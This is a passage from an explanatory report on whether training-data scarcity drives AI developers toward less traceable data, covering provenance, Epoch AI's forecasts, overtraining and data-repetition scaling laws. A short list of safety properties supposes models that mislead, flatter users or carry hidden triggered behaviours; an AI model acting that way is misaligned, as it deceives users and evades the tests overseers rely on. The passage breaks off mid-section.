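# Does data scarcity push AI developers toward less traceable training data, and does that make models less safe?

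## Training data, provenance and the claim to be tested

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its abilities depend heavily on its training data, the text a developer uses to set the model's internal numbers. People wrote most of that text, and developers took most of it from the public web. Demand for it has grown faster than supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expected models to use up the worthwhile public text between 2026 and 2032. Many people conclude from this that developers short of text will turn to material nobody can trace, and that this will make their models less safe. That conclusion conflates separate questions about economics, record-keeping, copyright law and the behaviour of trained models, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence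 about another.

### How text becomes a model

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. One token is about 0.8 of an English word. The main stages of training are much the same across developers, but few publish them in detail. Among those that do, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, did the same for six models from a university institute, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

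The K2 Team collected several web crawls, which are bulk copies of web pages downloaded by automated programs, and added Wikipedia, patents, legal texts, medical papers and old chat logs from a software support channel. It then sorted the pages by language, dropped unwanted web addresses and poor pages, cleaned up individual lines and removed personal information. It also deduplicated the whole collection. When two sources held the same document, the team kept the copy from the source it ranked higher, so the surviving copy carries one origin even if the text had appeared in several places. Three automatic classifiers scored the remaining documents, and each document took the highest of its three scores. The scored collection held about 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion documents, and the top tier made up 980 billion of those tokens.

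Pretraining is the long stage that follows. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 15.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to n.

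This sum does not depend on who wrote a document or whether they agreed to its use, unless the developer adds a source label to the text. A paragraph from a licensed encyclopaedia changes the parameters in the same way as the same paragraph from an anonymous copy. Any information the developer has about origins remains in its own files, outside the model.

After pretraining, many developers continue training with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. They call this midtraining, but the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, while the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 1.9 trillion in midtraining.

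Post-training shapes how the finished model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts take place in a reinforcement learning environment, which is a simulated task or workplace. The K2 Team's environments included isolated computers, search engines and simulated users. The model's own attempts supply much of the training text, but the environment also needs content. The files, messages and assignments in a simulated office can come from a program, another model or a real company.

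Synthetic data is training data that a model produces, and it can be used at any stage of training. It accounts for about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon*. Some of it is new text, including reasoning and answers for about 250 million mathematics problems, which the team generated with two existing models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Some of it is rewritten text. For example, the team used GPT-OSS to turn those worked solutions into study guides, interviews and debates. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Not all training on synthetic data is distillation, because a developer can also train a model on text that the same model wrote earlier.

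Closed commercial models use similar kinds of data. Anthropic says it trained its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

### The parts of provenance

Provenance is what someone knows about the history of a piece of data. The narrowest definitions come from archives. DCMI's *Provenance*, an entry in a standard vocabulary for describing documents, covers changes of ownership and custody that matter for authenticity, integrity and interpretation. NIST, the US standards institute, adds origin, development and location. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets, also includes licensing. For training data, it is convenient to divide provenance into origin, processing, chain of custody and permission.

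A text's origin is who or what made it, and when. For synthetic text, that includes the model and the prompt. A developer who knows which model wrote the text can check for that model's recurring patterns. For example, GPT-OSS ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote for the K2 Team with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, and the team removed the phrase. A developer who found the same tasks on an unmarked web page would have to guess that a model wrote them.

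Processing covers everything that happened to the text afterwards, such as filtering, translation, rewriting or the removal of names. Chain of custody covers who held the data and passed it on, and records of this are easily lost. *The Data Provenance Initiative* describes collections that successive compilers repackage and relicense until users treat them as a single dataset. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends a cryptographically signed log that people can add entries to but not remove them from, along with checksums that reveal tampering. A checksum can show that a file has not changed since the checksum was computed, but not whether the file was already bad at that point.

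Permission is what the people behind the data agreed to. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) lists it separately from copyright, terms of service and regulation. This is sensible because a use can be lawful without consent, and can also break a contract that the person who wrote the data never saw.

The same paper also calls for a data standard to record quality measures and offensive content. Those records are good documentation, but they shouldn't be part of the definition of provenance when the question is about safety. If toxic content counts as bad provenance, then bad provenance harms models by definition. On the narrower definition, a source has lower provenance if at least one of the four parts is missing or nobody can check it. Permission counts as missing if no one ever gave it.

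Whether training data is traceable also depends on who is trying to trace it. A developer may keep a full log and publish none of it, so the data can be traced inside the company but not outside it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that many models with downloadable weights are released without the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline or the list of rejected sources.

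### Traceability, quality, legality and safety

The mathematics solutions in *K2-Horizon* are about as traceable as training text can be. The team knows the problem set, the two generating models, the length limit and the filters. It does not know whether the answers are right, because it chose not to check them against reference solutions. It reasons that each token is a label for the text before it, so a solution that ends in a wrong answer still contains thousands of sound steps, and discarding it would do more harm than keeping the error. That may well be true for learning mathematics, but the argument does not cover whether the same tolerance is wise for text that shows a model deceiving or flattering someone.

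Those solutions can be traced back to Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, but for Qwen3 the trail stops there because, according to Ettinger and colleagues, its developers do not reveal its pretraining data. A developer training on the solutions still knows more about their origin than if a crawler had collected the same text from an unknown website. In that case, the developer would not know which model wrote them, what prompt the model was given, or even that a machine was involved.

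Text taken without permission can still be of high quality and have a known author, as is the case with many books from pirate sites. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) concerns Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of copyrighted books from such sites. According to the legal blog IP Update, the company particularly valued books with well-curated facts, structured analyses and compelling narratives. The judge held that training on books was lawful but that acquiring them from pirate sites was not. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports that a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, about $3,000 a book. If Anthropic had bought all the books instead, its legal position would have been completely different but the text would have been nearly the same, so it is difficult to see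 how the resulting model could have been any safer or more dangerous.

A purchased archive of company email has a named seller, a dated contract and messages from known accounts, but the people who wrote those messages did not agree to anything. Knowing where data came from does not establish consent. The photo-app company Everalbum trained a facial recognition tool on pictures that its own users had uploaded, so it knew exactly where they came from. The US Federal Trade Commission still ordered it to delete its algorithms. IAPP reports that this was partly because the company could not demonstrate where it had obtained valid consent.

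A document's safety is also separate from its traceability. An anonymous forum post about mending a bicycle is untraceable but harmless, while a licensed laboratory manual with a named author might teach a model something dangerous. Developers already treat these as separate problems. The pipeline in *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, has separate filters for consent, toxicity and quality, and a document can pass any one of them and fail the others.

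### The claim in three links

Nicola Jones gave the usual version of the story in a December 2024 feature for Nature: developers have nearly exhausted the conventional datasets, so they are generating text and looking into unconventional and private sources. Jones also quoted Villalobos, whose forecast had prompted much of the concern, doubting that anyone at the large companies was panicking. To get from that story to a conclusion about safety takes three steps:

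1. Human text becomes scarce relative to computation.
2. Scarcity, and not something else, moves developers to less traceable sources.
3. Those sources make models less safe, or harder to check.

Any of these can fail even if the others hold. Scarcity here means that developers have more computing power than they can usefully apply to the available text. It might not occur if the stock of text is larger than forecasters think, or if models come to learn more from each token.

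Even if developers use more untraceable sources as data becomes scarce, that does not show that scarcity is the cause. They might buy office records because they want models that can do office work, or generate text because it is cheap. The K2 Team says it made synthetic data to shift the mix toward chosen subjects and to supply things that are rare in natural text, such as reasoning written out in full. That is a shortage of one kind of text, and a team with ten times as many web pages might have done the same. Villalobos and colleagues forecast an overall shortage of text but not a rush to private data. They thought large-scale use of private messages unlikely because of legal obstacles and because rival companies hold the messages on separate platforms.

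Training data should count as less traceable only if its origins are harder to trace than those of the web crawls developers have always used. NSA warns that nobody can assume web-scale datasets are clean, accurate or free of malicious content. A developer that replaces anonymous web pages with text from its own model, and logs that model's output, has better records of where its data came from.

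A missing record cannot change a model directly, because the model is trained only on the tokens. It makes a model less safe only if training on the text causes bad behaviour and a record of the text's origin would have led someone to leave it out. So it matters whether poorly documented sources contain more harmful material, and whether a filter that reads only the text would have caught it anyway. The difficulty of checking a model is a separate problem, which can arise even when the model behaves well. Ettinger and colleagues can trace their model's reasoning back to training documents because they hold the documents and have published them. Investigators without that access can observe what a model does but will struggle to find out why.

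"Less safe" needs some unpacking too. A model that writes duller prose or fails at algebra has lost quality, and has not thereby become dangerous. Developers test for more specific things. Anthropic's alignment assessment from June 2026, for instance, has separate headings for harmful behaviour, misleading users and a review of the training data. The properties that bear on the claim are these:

- honesty, meaning that the model's statements fit the information it has and do not mislead the user;
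- sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy;
- harmful intent, a tendency to recommend or work toward damage that nobody requested;
- hidden behaviours, which appear only on a particular trigger and stay out of sight in ordinary tests;
- leakage of private data, when personal details from the training text resurface in the output;
- how well anyone can detect these faults and correct them.

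Provenance matters most obviously for correcting a model. Longpre and colleagues point out that methods for removing data from a model after training have limited reliability and can damage the model in other ways. The dependable remedy is to remove the offending documents and retrain, which is expensive and possible only if the developer knows which documents they were.

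## When demand for human text overtakes supply

Villalobos and colleagues made the most cited forecast of when human text would become scarce relative to computation. They compared the effective stock of text with the size of the datasets in the largest training runs. The effective stock is all the public human text worth training on, adjusted for quality and for how often a developer can usefully reuse it. The forecast date is when the two curves cross, at which point a single run would use the entire stock.

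When demand overtakes supply, developers run short of additional text for the next, larger model. They can all still use the existing text, because a web page remains after a model has trained on it. The shortage differs in this way from a gold rush that depletes a finite resource, which is how Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, described the situation, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024).

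### Counting the stock

Nobody has a catalogue of the public web, so the team estimated its size from Google's search results. It picked 100 words, some common and some rare, measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, the public web archive that many open datasets are built from, has 75 billion unique addresses.

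These counts are uncertain. For the same word, Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface the team used. The index also shows no steady growth over the past decade, although the number of internet users rises by nearly 2% a year. The team suggests that dead links may cancel out new pages, Google may drop low-value pages, or the team's own methods may miss growth outside the West. In any case, the supply curve is almost flat compared with the demand curve.

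The raw total includes a lot of text that nobody would want to train on, and it counts each document once. Two adjustments turn it into the effective stock:

effective stock = raw tokens × share worth training on × number of useful passes

A full pass through a dataset is called an epoch (unrelated to Epoch AI). Training for several epochs does little harm, so a document can count more than once toward the effective stock. To illustrate the formula with round numbers, suppose the web holds 500 trillion tokens, a fifth of them survive filtering, and each remaining token counts three times. The effective stock is then 300 trillion tokens, though it contains only 100 trillion tokens of different text. The published estimate is also about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

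### Where the curves cross

The team projected demand for text in two ways. The first projection extends the past growth of training datasets. The second starts from a forecast of the computing power available to the largest training run and works out how much text that run would need.

This takes two rules of thumb. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications that chips perform. And in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that for a fixed amount of computation the best result comes from roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Their example was a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training at this ratio is compute-optimal. Together the rules give

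D = √(20C/6),

so four times the computation calls for only twice the text. The rest of the increase goes into a larger model.

The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money slow the one based on computation. The team averaged the two projections' cumulative probability distributions, weighting them equally. They acknowledged that extending the past trend seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about computing power, but kept that projection to represent their uncertainty. In the combined projection, the median year in which demand reaches the stock of human text is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

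We can check the crossing point by substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND, which gives C = 0.3D². For 300 trillion tokens, that is 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, and the model would have 15 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10²⁸ because the curves on their chart meet at about 400 trillion tokens, and 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² is 4.8 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so the two answers are roughly four months apart.

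Because of the same growth rate, even such a vague estimate of the stock can produce a fairly narrow range of dates. A training run would use up a stock of 100 trillion tokens at 3 × 10²⁷ operations and a stock of 1,000 trillion at 3 × 10²⁹, and training compute grows by that factor of a hundred in less than three years. The rest of the spread in dates comes from uncertainty about demand.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that compute had gone into compute-optimal pretraining, it would have needed 41 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would reach 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations about two and a half years later, around the start of 2028.

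Adding private text would not change the date much. The team put closed platforms such as Facebook at about one quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) and messaging apps at about the same. Adding both to the upper estimate for the indexed web would triple the supply and delay the crossing by about a year and a half. The messaging figure may be too low, because the team converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7. Correcting the conversion would add only months to the delay. A developer who wanted private messages purely for their volume would take on serious legal risk for a short delay.

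### Overtraining brings the date forward

Compute-optimal training gives the best model for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Producing one token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model needs less compute every time somebody uses it. A developer can make up for the smaller size by training on more text. This practice, called overtraining, uses up the stock of human text sooner.

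For example, Meta trained Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That is 214 tokens per parameter, nearly 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. By the 6ND rule, the training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A compute-optimal model trained with the same number of operations would have had about 230 billion parameters and used 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta therefore used more than three times as much text and got a model that costs less than a third as much to run.

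In general, a developer who overtrains by a factor k uses 20k tokens per parameter, and the stock runs out at C = 0.3D²/k. For a stock of 300 trillion tokens and computation growing fivefold a year, the results are:

| Overtraining factor | Tokens per parameter | Operations at which the stock runs out | How much earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (compute-optimal) | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | – |
| 5 | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 1 year |
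| 10 | 200 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 years |

These shifts fit the dates Villalobos and colleagues published, 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold. The 2025 date depends on developers overtraining their largest models a hundredfold, which they tend not to do because it costs too much. At that ratio, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have needed about 400 trillion tokens, ten times as many as any developer reported for a model that year.

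How far should a developer overtrain? The team built a small economic model to find out. The developer sells I tokens at price P and chooses N and D to maximise

I(P − 2N) − 6ND,

which is revenue minus the computation for running and training the model, within a fixed total budget. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. If customers are not very sensitive to price, the best policy is close to compute-optimal. With greater sensitivity it is about fivefold overtraining, and if customers also care more about quality it can reach a hundredfold. The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the text, though. A developer who had to buy its text, or defend a lawsuit over it, would have a reason to overtrain less.

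Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and this makes the ratio harder to interpret. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is 15.5 tokens per parameter, slightly below the compute-optimal ratio, or 484 per active parameter, about 24 times that ratio. The compute-optimal ratio of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so neither figure clearly shows how far Moonshot overtrained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* counts active parameters and finds that the ratio in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, reaching about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio in recent models. The shift to mixtures of experts probably accounts for some of that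 increase.

### How the forecasts have done

The 2024 forecast replaced an earlier one that now looks much less accurate. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text in early or mid-2024, depending on the demand projection. The 90% interval for each projection ended in 2025.

They had started from the kinds of text in well-known datasets. They estimated how much text existed in digitised books, public code and scientific papers, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. That gave an estimate of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range from 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion.

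Demand grew about as they expected. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the central estimate of the whole stock. A year later Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, well above the top of the estimated range. Some of those words may be synthetic or repeated, but the estimate of supply was clearly too low.

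The team raised its estimate for two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than books and papers, which multiplied the high-quality stock by about five. They had also found that developers can repeat text several times without much loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Applying both factors to the original 10 trillion tokens gives between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, a little under the 300 trillion that the team published. Both findings increased how much existing text developers can use, so the effective stock could grow again with similar discoveries, or shrink if filtered web text turns out to be worse than it looks.

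The 2022 forecast was also more cautious than its dates suggest. The team called its assumptions unrealistic because they allowed for no major gains in data efficiency. It estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow model scaling by 2040.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, because its median date is still more than a year away. Epoch AI's page for it showed no revision as of May 2026. The size of current datasets gives some indication of whether the forecast is on track. If datasets grew steadily from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion in 2028, they would grow by a factor of about 2.3 each year, reaching roughly 34 trillion in 2025 and 77 trillion in 2026.

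Several developers have disclosed totals to compare with this. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which quotes developers' statements, covers models up to February 2026, including the one described in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Figures for later models come from technical reports such as *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 |
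| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 23 |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 |
| German-English open model (first phase only) | July 2026 | 23 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 15.1 |

The largest datasets of 2025 are on the line, but those of 2026 are far below it. The largest 2026 dataset in the tracker is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 30.5 trillion tokens, about half of which are a mixture of text and images.

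The amount of human text is smaller still, because these totals count every token that a model trains on, including synthetic and repeated text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* counts one set of mathematics examples twice, turning 191 billion tokens into 381 billion. *Nemotron 3 Nano* divides its web text into five groups, two of which are synthetic. About two-thirds of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* notes that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers.

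The shortfall has at least three possible explanations, with different implications. One is that the developers with the most computing power no longer publish their dataset sizes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold them for several of their most resource-intensive models. The forecast is about the largest training runs, so the most relevant evidence is missing. The models in the table mostly come from developers with smaller budgets, so a gap between them and the projection does not show that the largest models have fallen behind it.

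A shortage of chips could also delay the point at which demand for text overtakes supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining partly to this shortage and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. According to an Epoch AI researcher, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. If pretraining grows more slowly than total computation, demand for text will too, and it will overtake supply later than 2028.

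The remaining explanation is that usable text is already scarce, at least for developers who rely on public archives. The K2 Team had 6.75 trillion tokens left after filtering and deduplicating its collection. Four passes over that many tokens would come to 27 trillion, close to the largest totals of 2026. That may be a coincidence, and a team with looser filters, more languages or more crawls would have kept more. But an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens includes much text that a search engine can find and an ordinary developer may not have. If a shortage of usable text is what holds developers back, the disclosed totals should stay flat even when chips become plentiful.

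### Text that is public but off limits

The effective stock also includes text regardless of whether developers have permission to use it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated crawlers may visit and which pages they may read, but the file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. A website can also prohibit crawling or AI training in its terms of service.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly such restrictions were spreading by comparing old and current versions of robots.txt and the terms of service for about 14,000 web domains. These domains had supplied text to three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In the year from 2023 to 2024, new restrictions in robots.txt closed off about 5% of all tokens in C4, and about 28% of those from the largest and most actively maintained sources. Terms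 of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The two sets of rules often disagreed, so a developer who wanted to follow them could not always tell what a site allowed.

If 45% of the effective stock became unavailable, 165 trillion tokens would remain, and a compute-optimal run would exhaust them at about 8 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 2.7 × 10²⁸. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would happen only nine months sooner. Losing the best-maintained sources could still hurt more than this suggests, because a token from a newspaper or reference site is probably worth more than an average one, and up-to-date sources are hard to replace with old crawls.

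Since the audit, blocking has become easier and some sites have begun to charge crawlers for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also began testing paid crawling, in which a site sets a price per request and a crawler whose operator has not agreed to pay receives a "payment required" message instead of the page. Larger publishers negotiate directly. The New York Times, for example, licensed its content to Amazon for training in May 2025, as Stanford HAI reports.

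Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher, calls the result a "data winter" in Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* (2026). Verhulst argues that the world has plenty of data, but that holders are closing off access because companies took it without asking, and that private, often opaque agreements are replacing open collections. Small developers and independent researchers lose the most because they cannot afford these agreements.

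These restrictions can improve provenance or weaken it. A licensed newspaper archive comes with a known author, seller and contract, so the developer has better records than it would for the same articles in a web crawl. But a developer who keeps using an old copy of a site that has since opted out has a weaker claim to permission, even though the text is the same. Some of the decline in provenance therefore comes from website owners changing their rules while developers keep using the same sources.

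### Has the text run out?

Several prominent people say demand for human text has already overtaken supply. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. In January 2025 Elon Musk said AI training had used up more or less all of human knowledge the previous year. Neema Raphael, Goldman Sachs's chief data officer, said later in 2025 that developers had run out of data, but that companies still held a lot of useful information of their own. The AI Index reports the claims about peak data alongside Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032, but does not estimate the stock of human text independently.

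Taken literally, Musk's claim does not fit the numbers. The largest disclosed dataset has 40 trillion tokens, which is about 13% of the effective stock and less than half the low estimate of 100 trillion. Epoch AI also finds that unfiltered Common Crawl is about ten times the size of the largest training datasets. Musk's own company did not act as if further training were pointless either, since it released Grok 4 six months later.

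But Musk and Villalobos are counting different things. People who say the text has run out usually seem to mean that developers have already collected the obvious good sources, such as books, papers, encyclopaedias, public code and the better websites. That is plausible, since the largest datasets of 2025 exceed Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues ask when one training run would use all the text worth using, including ordinary web pages and several repetitions of each. By that standard, the text had not run out by 2026, at least for any developer that publishes its totals. Verhulst asks how much text a developer can get with the holder's agreement, which may be too little for a small company even when trillions of tokens are available on the open web.

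A developer's choice of sources probably depends more on the value of the next batch of text than on when all the text will run out. Good text becomes scarce long before text in general does. Only 980 billion of the K2 Team's 6.75 trillion tokens reached its top tier, so the team would have run short of its best material at a small fraction of the stock of text that Epoch AI estimates. A developer in that position has a reason in 2026 to look for something better than the remaining web pages, whether or not text runs out in 2028. It has no particular reason, however, to prefer a source with poor records.

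Progress would not stop at once even if demand for human text overtook supply. With the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, a developer could keep enlarging the model, which is known as undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more computation, and progress would slow over three to six years before levelling off. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, which is within a factor of ten of the size of Common Crawl, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI companies have so far spent far less on data than on computing power. The researchers expect that to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck, and they expect much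 of the money to go into ways to get more out of existing text.

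## Ways to train with less new text

A developer that runs short of text can train several times on the text it has, enlarge the model, change the training method, or train the model on tasks that a program can score. If any of these works as well as new text and costs no more, scarcity gives the developer no reason to accept less traceable data. Reusing text also leaves each document's origin and permissions unchanged.

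### Repeating the same text

The standard measurements come from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models on web text, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, repeating the text up to 1,500 times for some of them. Training on the same text a few times worked almost as well as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss (its prediction error on text kept out of training) only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

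To describe the decline beyond that point, they assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what is left to learn from a token each time it sees it. The value of each further pass then shrinks by a constant factor, and the total comes to approximately

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would train the model equally well. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at 15.4. Four epochs mean three repeats, so the text is worth 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7 times its size in fresh text. Forty epochs mean 39 repeats, which makes it worth about 15.2 times its size. The fourth pass is worth 85% of a pass over fresh text, and the fortieth about 8%. However many times the text is repeated, it cannot be worth more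 than 16.4 times its size.

By this formula, four passes over the K2 Team's 6.75 trillion tokens would be worth about 25 trillion fresh ones. The same study found that a developer can replace up to half of its English text with Python code without hurting results on language tasks. Doubling a text collection with code and training on it four times gives eight times as many training tokens, which its researchers expected to be about as good as eight times as much fresh data.

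The figure for 40 epochs is too generous, because the formula allows the benefit of repeating data to level off but not to decline. In practice, the loss eventually rises because the model overfits, meaning that it fits the particular documents in its training set at the expense of text in general. Some of the 2023 team's models did this at 44 epochs. The team excluded such outliers when it fitted the formula, because it assumed that better settings would prevent the problem. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that the loss rises again after too many repeats, for both specialised and general text.

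Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a different formula. They count repeated tokens at full value and then add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is about 0.023 under ordinary settings. A compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, so three repeats add only 0.0035 to a loss of around 3. A model with as many parameters as there are different tokens pays 20 times that. Repetition is therefore nearly free for a small model and expensive for a large one. In the fuller version of the formula, each repeat also does more damage than the one before.

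This reverses the 2023 advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended spending extra computation mainly on more passes with a smaller model. Lovelace and colleagues traced that recommendation to the starting coefficients, which came from DeepMind's experiments and fitted the 2023 runs badly. When they refitted the coefficients to the 2023 team's own data, the formula favoured larger models and fewer passes. They also tested both formulas with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes as the best choice, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) None of the models used to fit the new formula had more than about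 a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether its exponents hold for frontier models.

The number of useful passes also increases with the size of the collection. Yan, Wen and colleagues proved this for a simple statistical model in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), then trained a small language model on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. With a billion tokens, the average pass was worth three-quarters as much as fresh text after about five epochs. With more tokens, it took more epochs to reach that point. Under the 2023 formula, that point comes at 11 or 12 epochs for a collection of any size. The kind of text may matter too. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data when it trained Phi-4.

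Repeating some documents more than others is riskier than repeating all of them equally. It can happen by choice, when a developer repeats only its best documents, or by accident, because filters miss some duplicates in every web collection. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used fresh documents for 90% of training and repeated a small set for the other 10%. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, the peak was at about 155 repeats, where the model did no better than one trained without repetition using 67% of the computation. The peak came at fewer repeats in larger models. Extending that trend to 7 billion parameters, far outside the range they measured, puts the peak at about eight repeats.

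Repeating data also carries a safety risk, even though it doesn't change where the data comes from. A model trained on the same passage many times is more likely to memorise it, including any names and addresses. Muennighoff and colleagues found that removing duplicates did not improve their models' benchmark scores, but noted that it might still reduce memorisation, which those benchmarks do not measure.

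In any case, repetition cannot postpone the forecast date of 2028, because Villalobos and colleagues already counted it in the effective stock.

### Larger models on the same text

The usual formula for the loss shows how much a developer can gain by undertraining, which means enlarging the model while the text stays fixed:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that remains because no model can fully predict language. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. A larger model reduces only the second term.

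In Muennighoff and colleagues' version of the formula, both exponents are 0.353, and compute-optimal training makes the error from limited model size equal to the error from limited text. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would therefore remove only half of the avoidable error. Increasing parameters and text together would halve that error with 2^(2/0.353), or about 50, times as much computation, so enlarging the model on fixed text can help no more than a roughly 50-fold increase in ordinary training computation. Villalobos and colleagues got their hundredfold limit from a similar formula, in what they call a toy model.

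The returns fall quickly before that point. By the same formula, using ten times the computation on fixed text helps about as much as a sixfold increase in ordinary training, and using a hundred times helps about as much as an 18-fold increase. The formula also leaves out overfitting, which can cancel the gain unless the developer changes other settings. A bigger model also costs more to run, which would undo the savings developers now get by overtraining smaller models.

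### Getting more from each token

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. A compute-optimal model for that much text would have 10 million parameters. With ordinary settings, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size.

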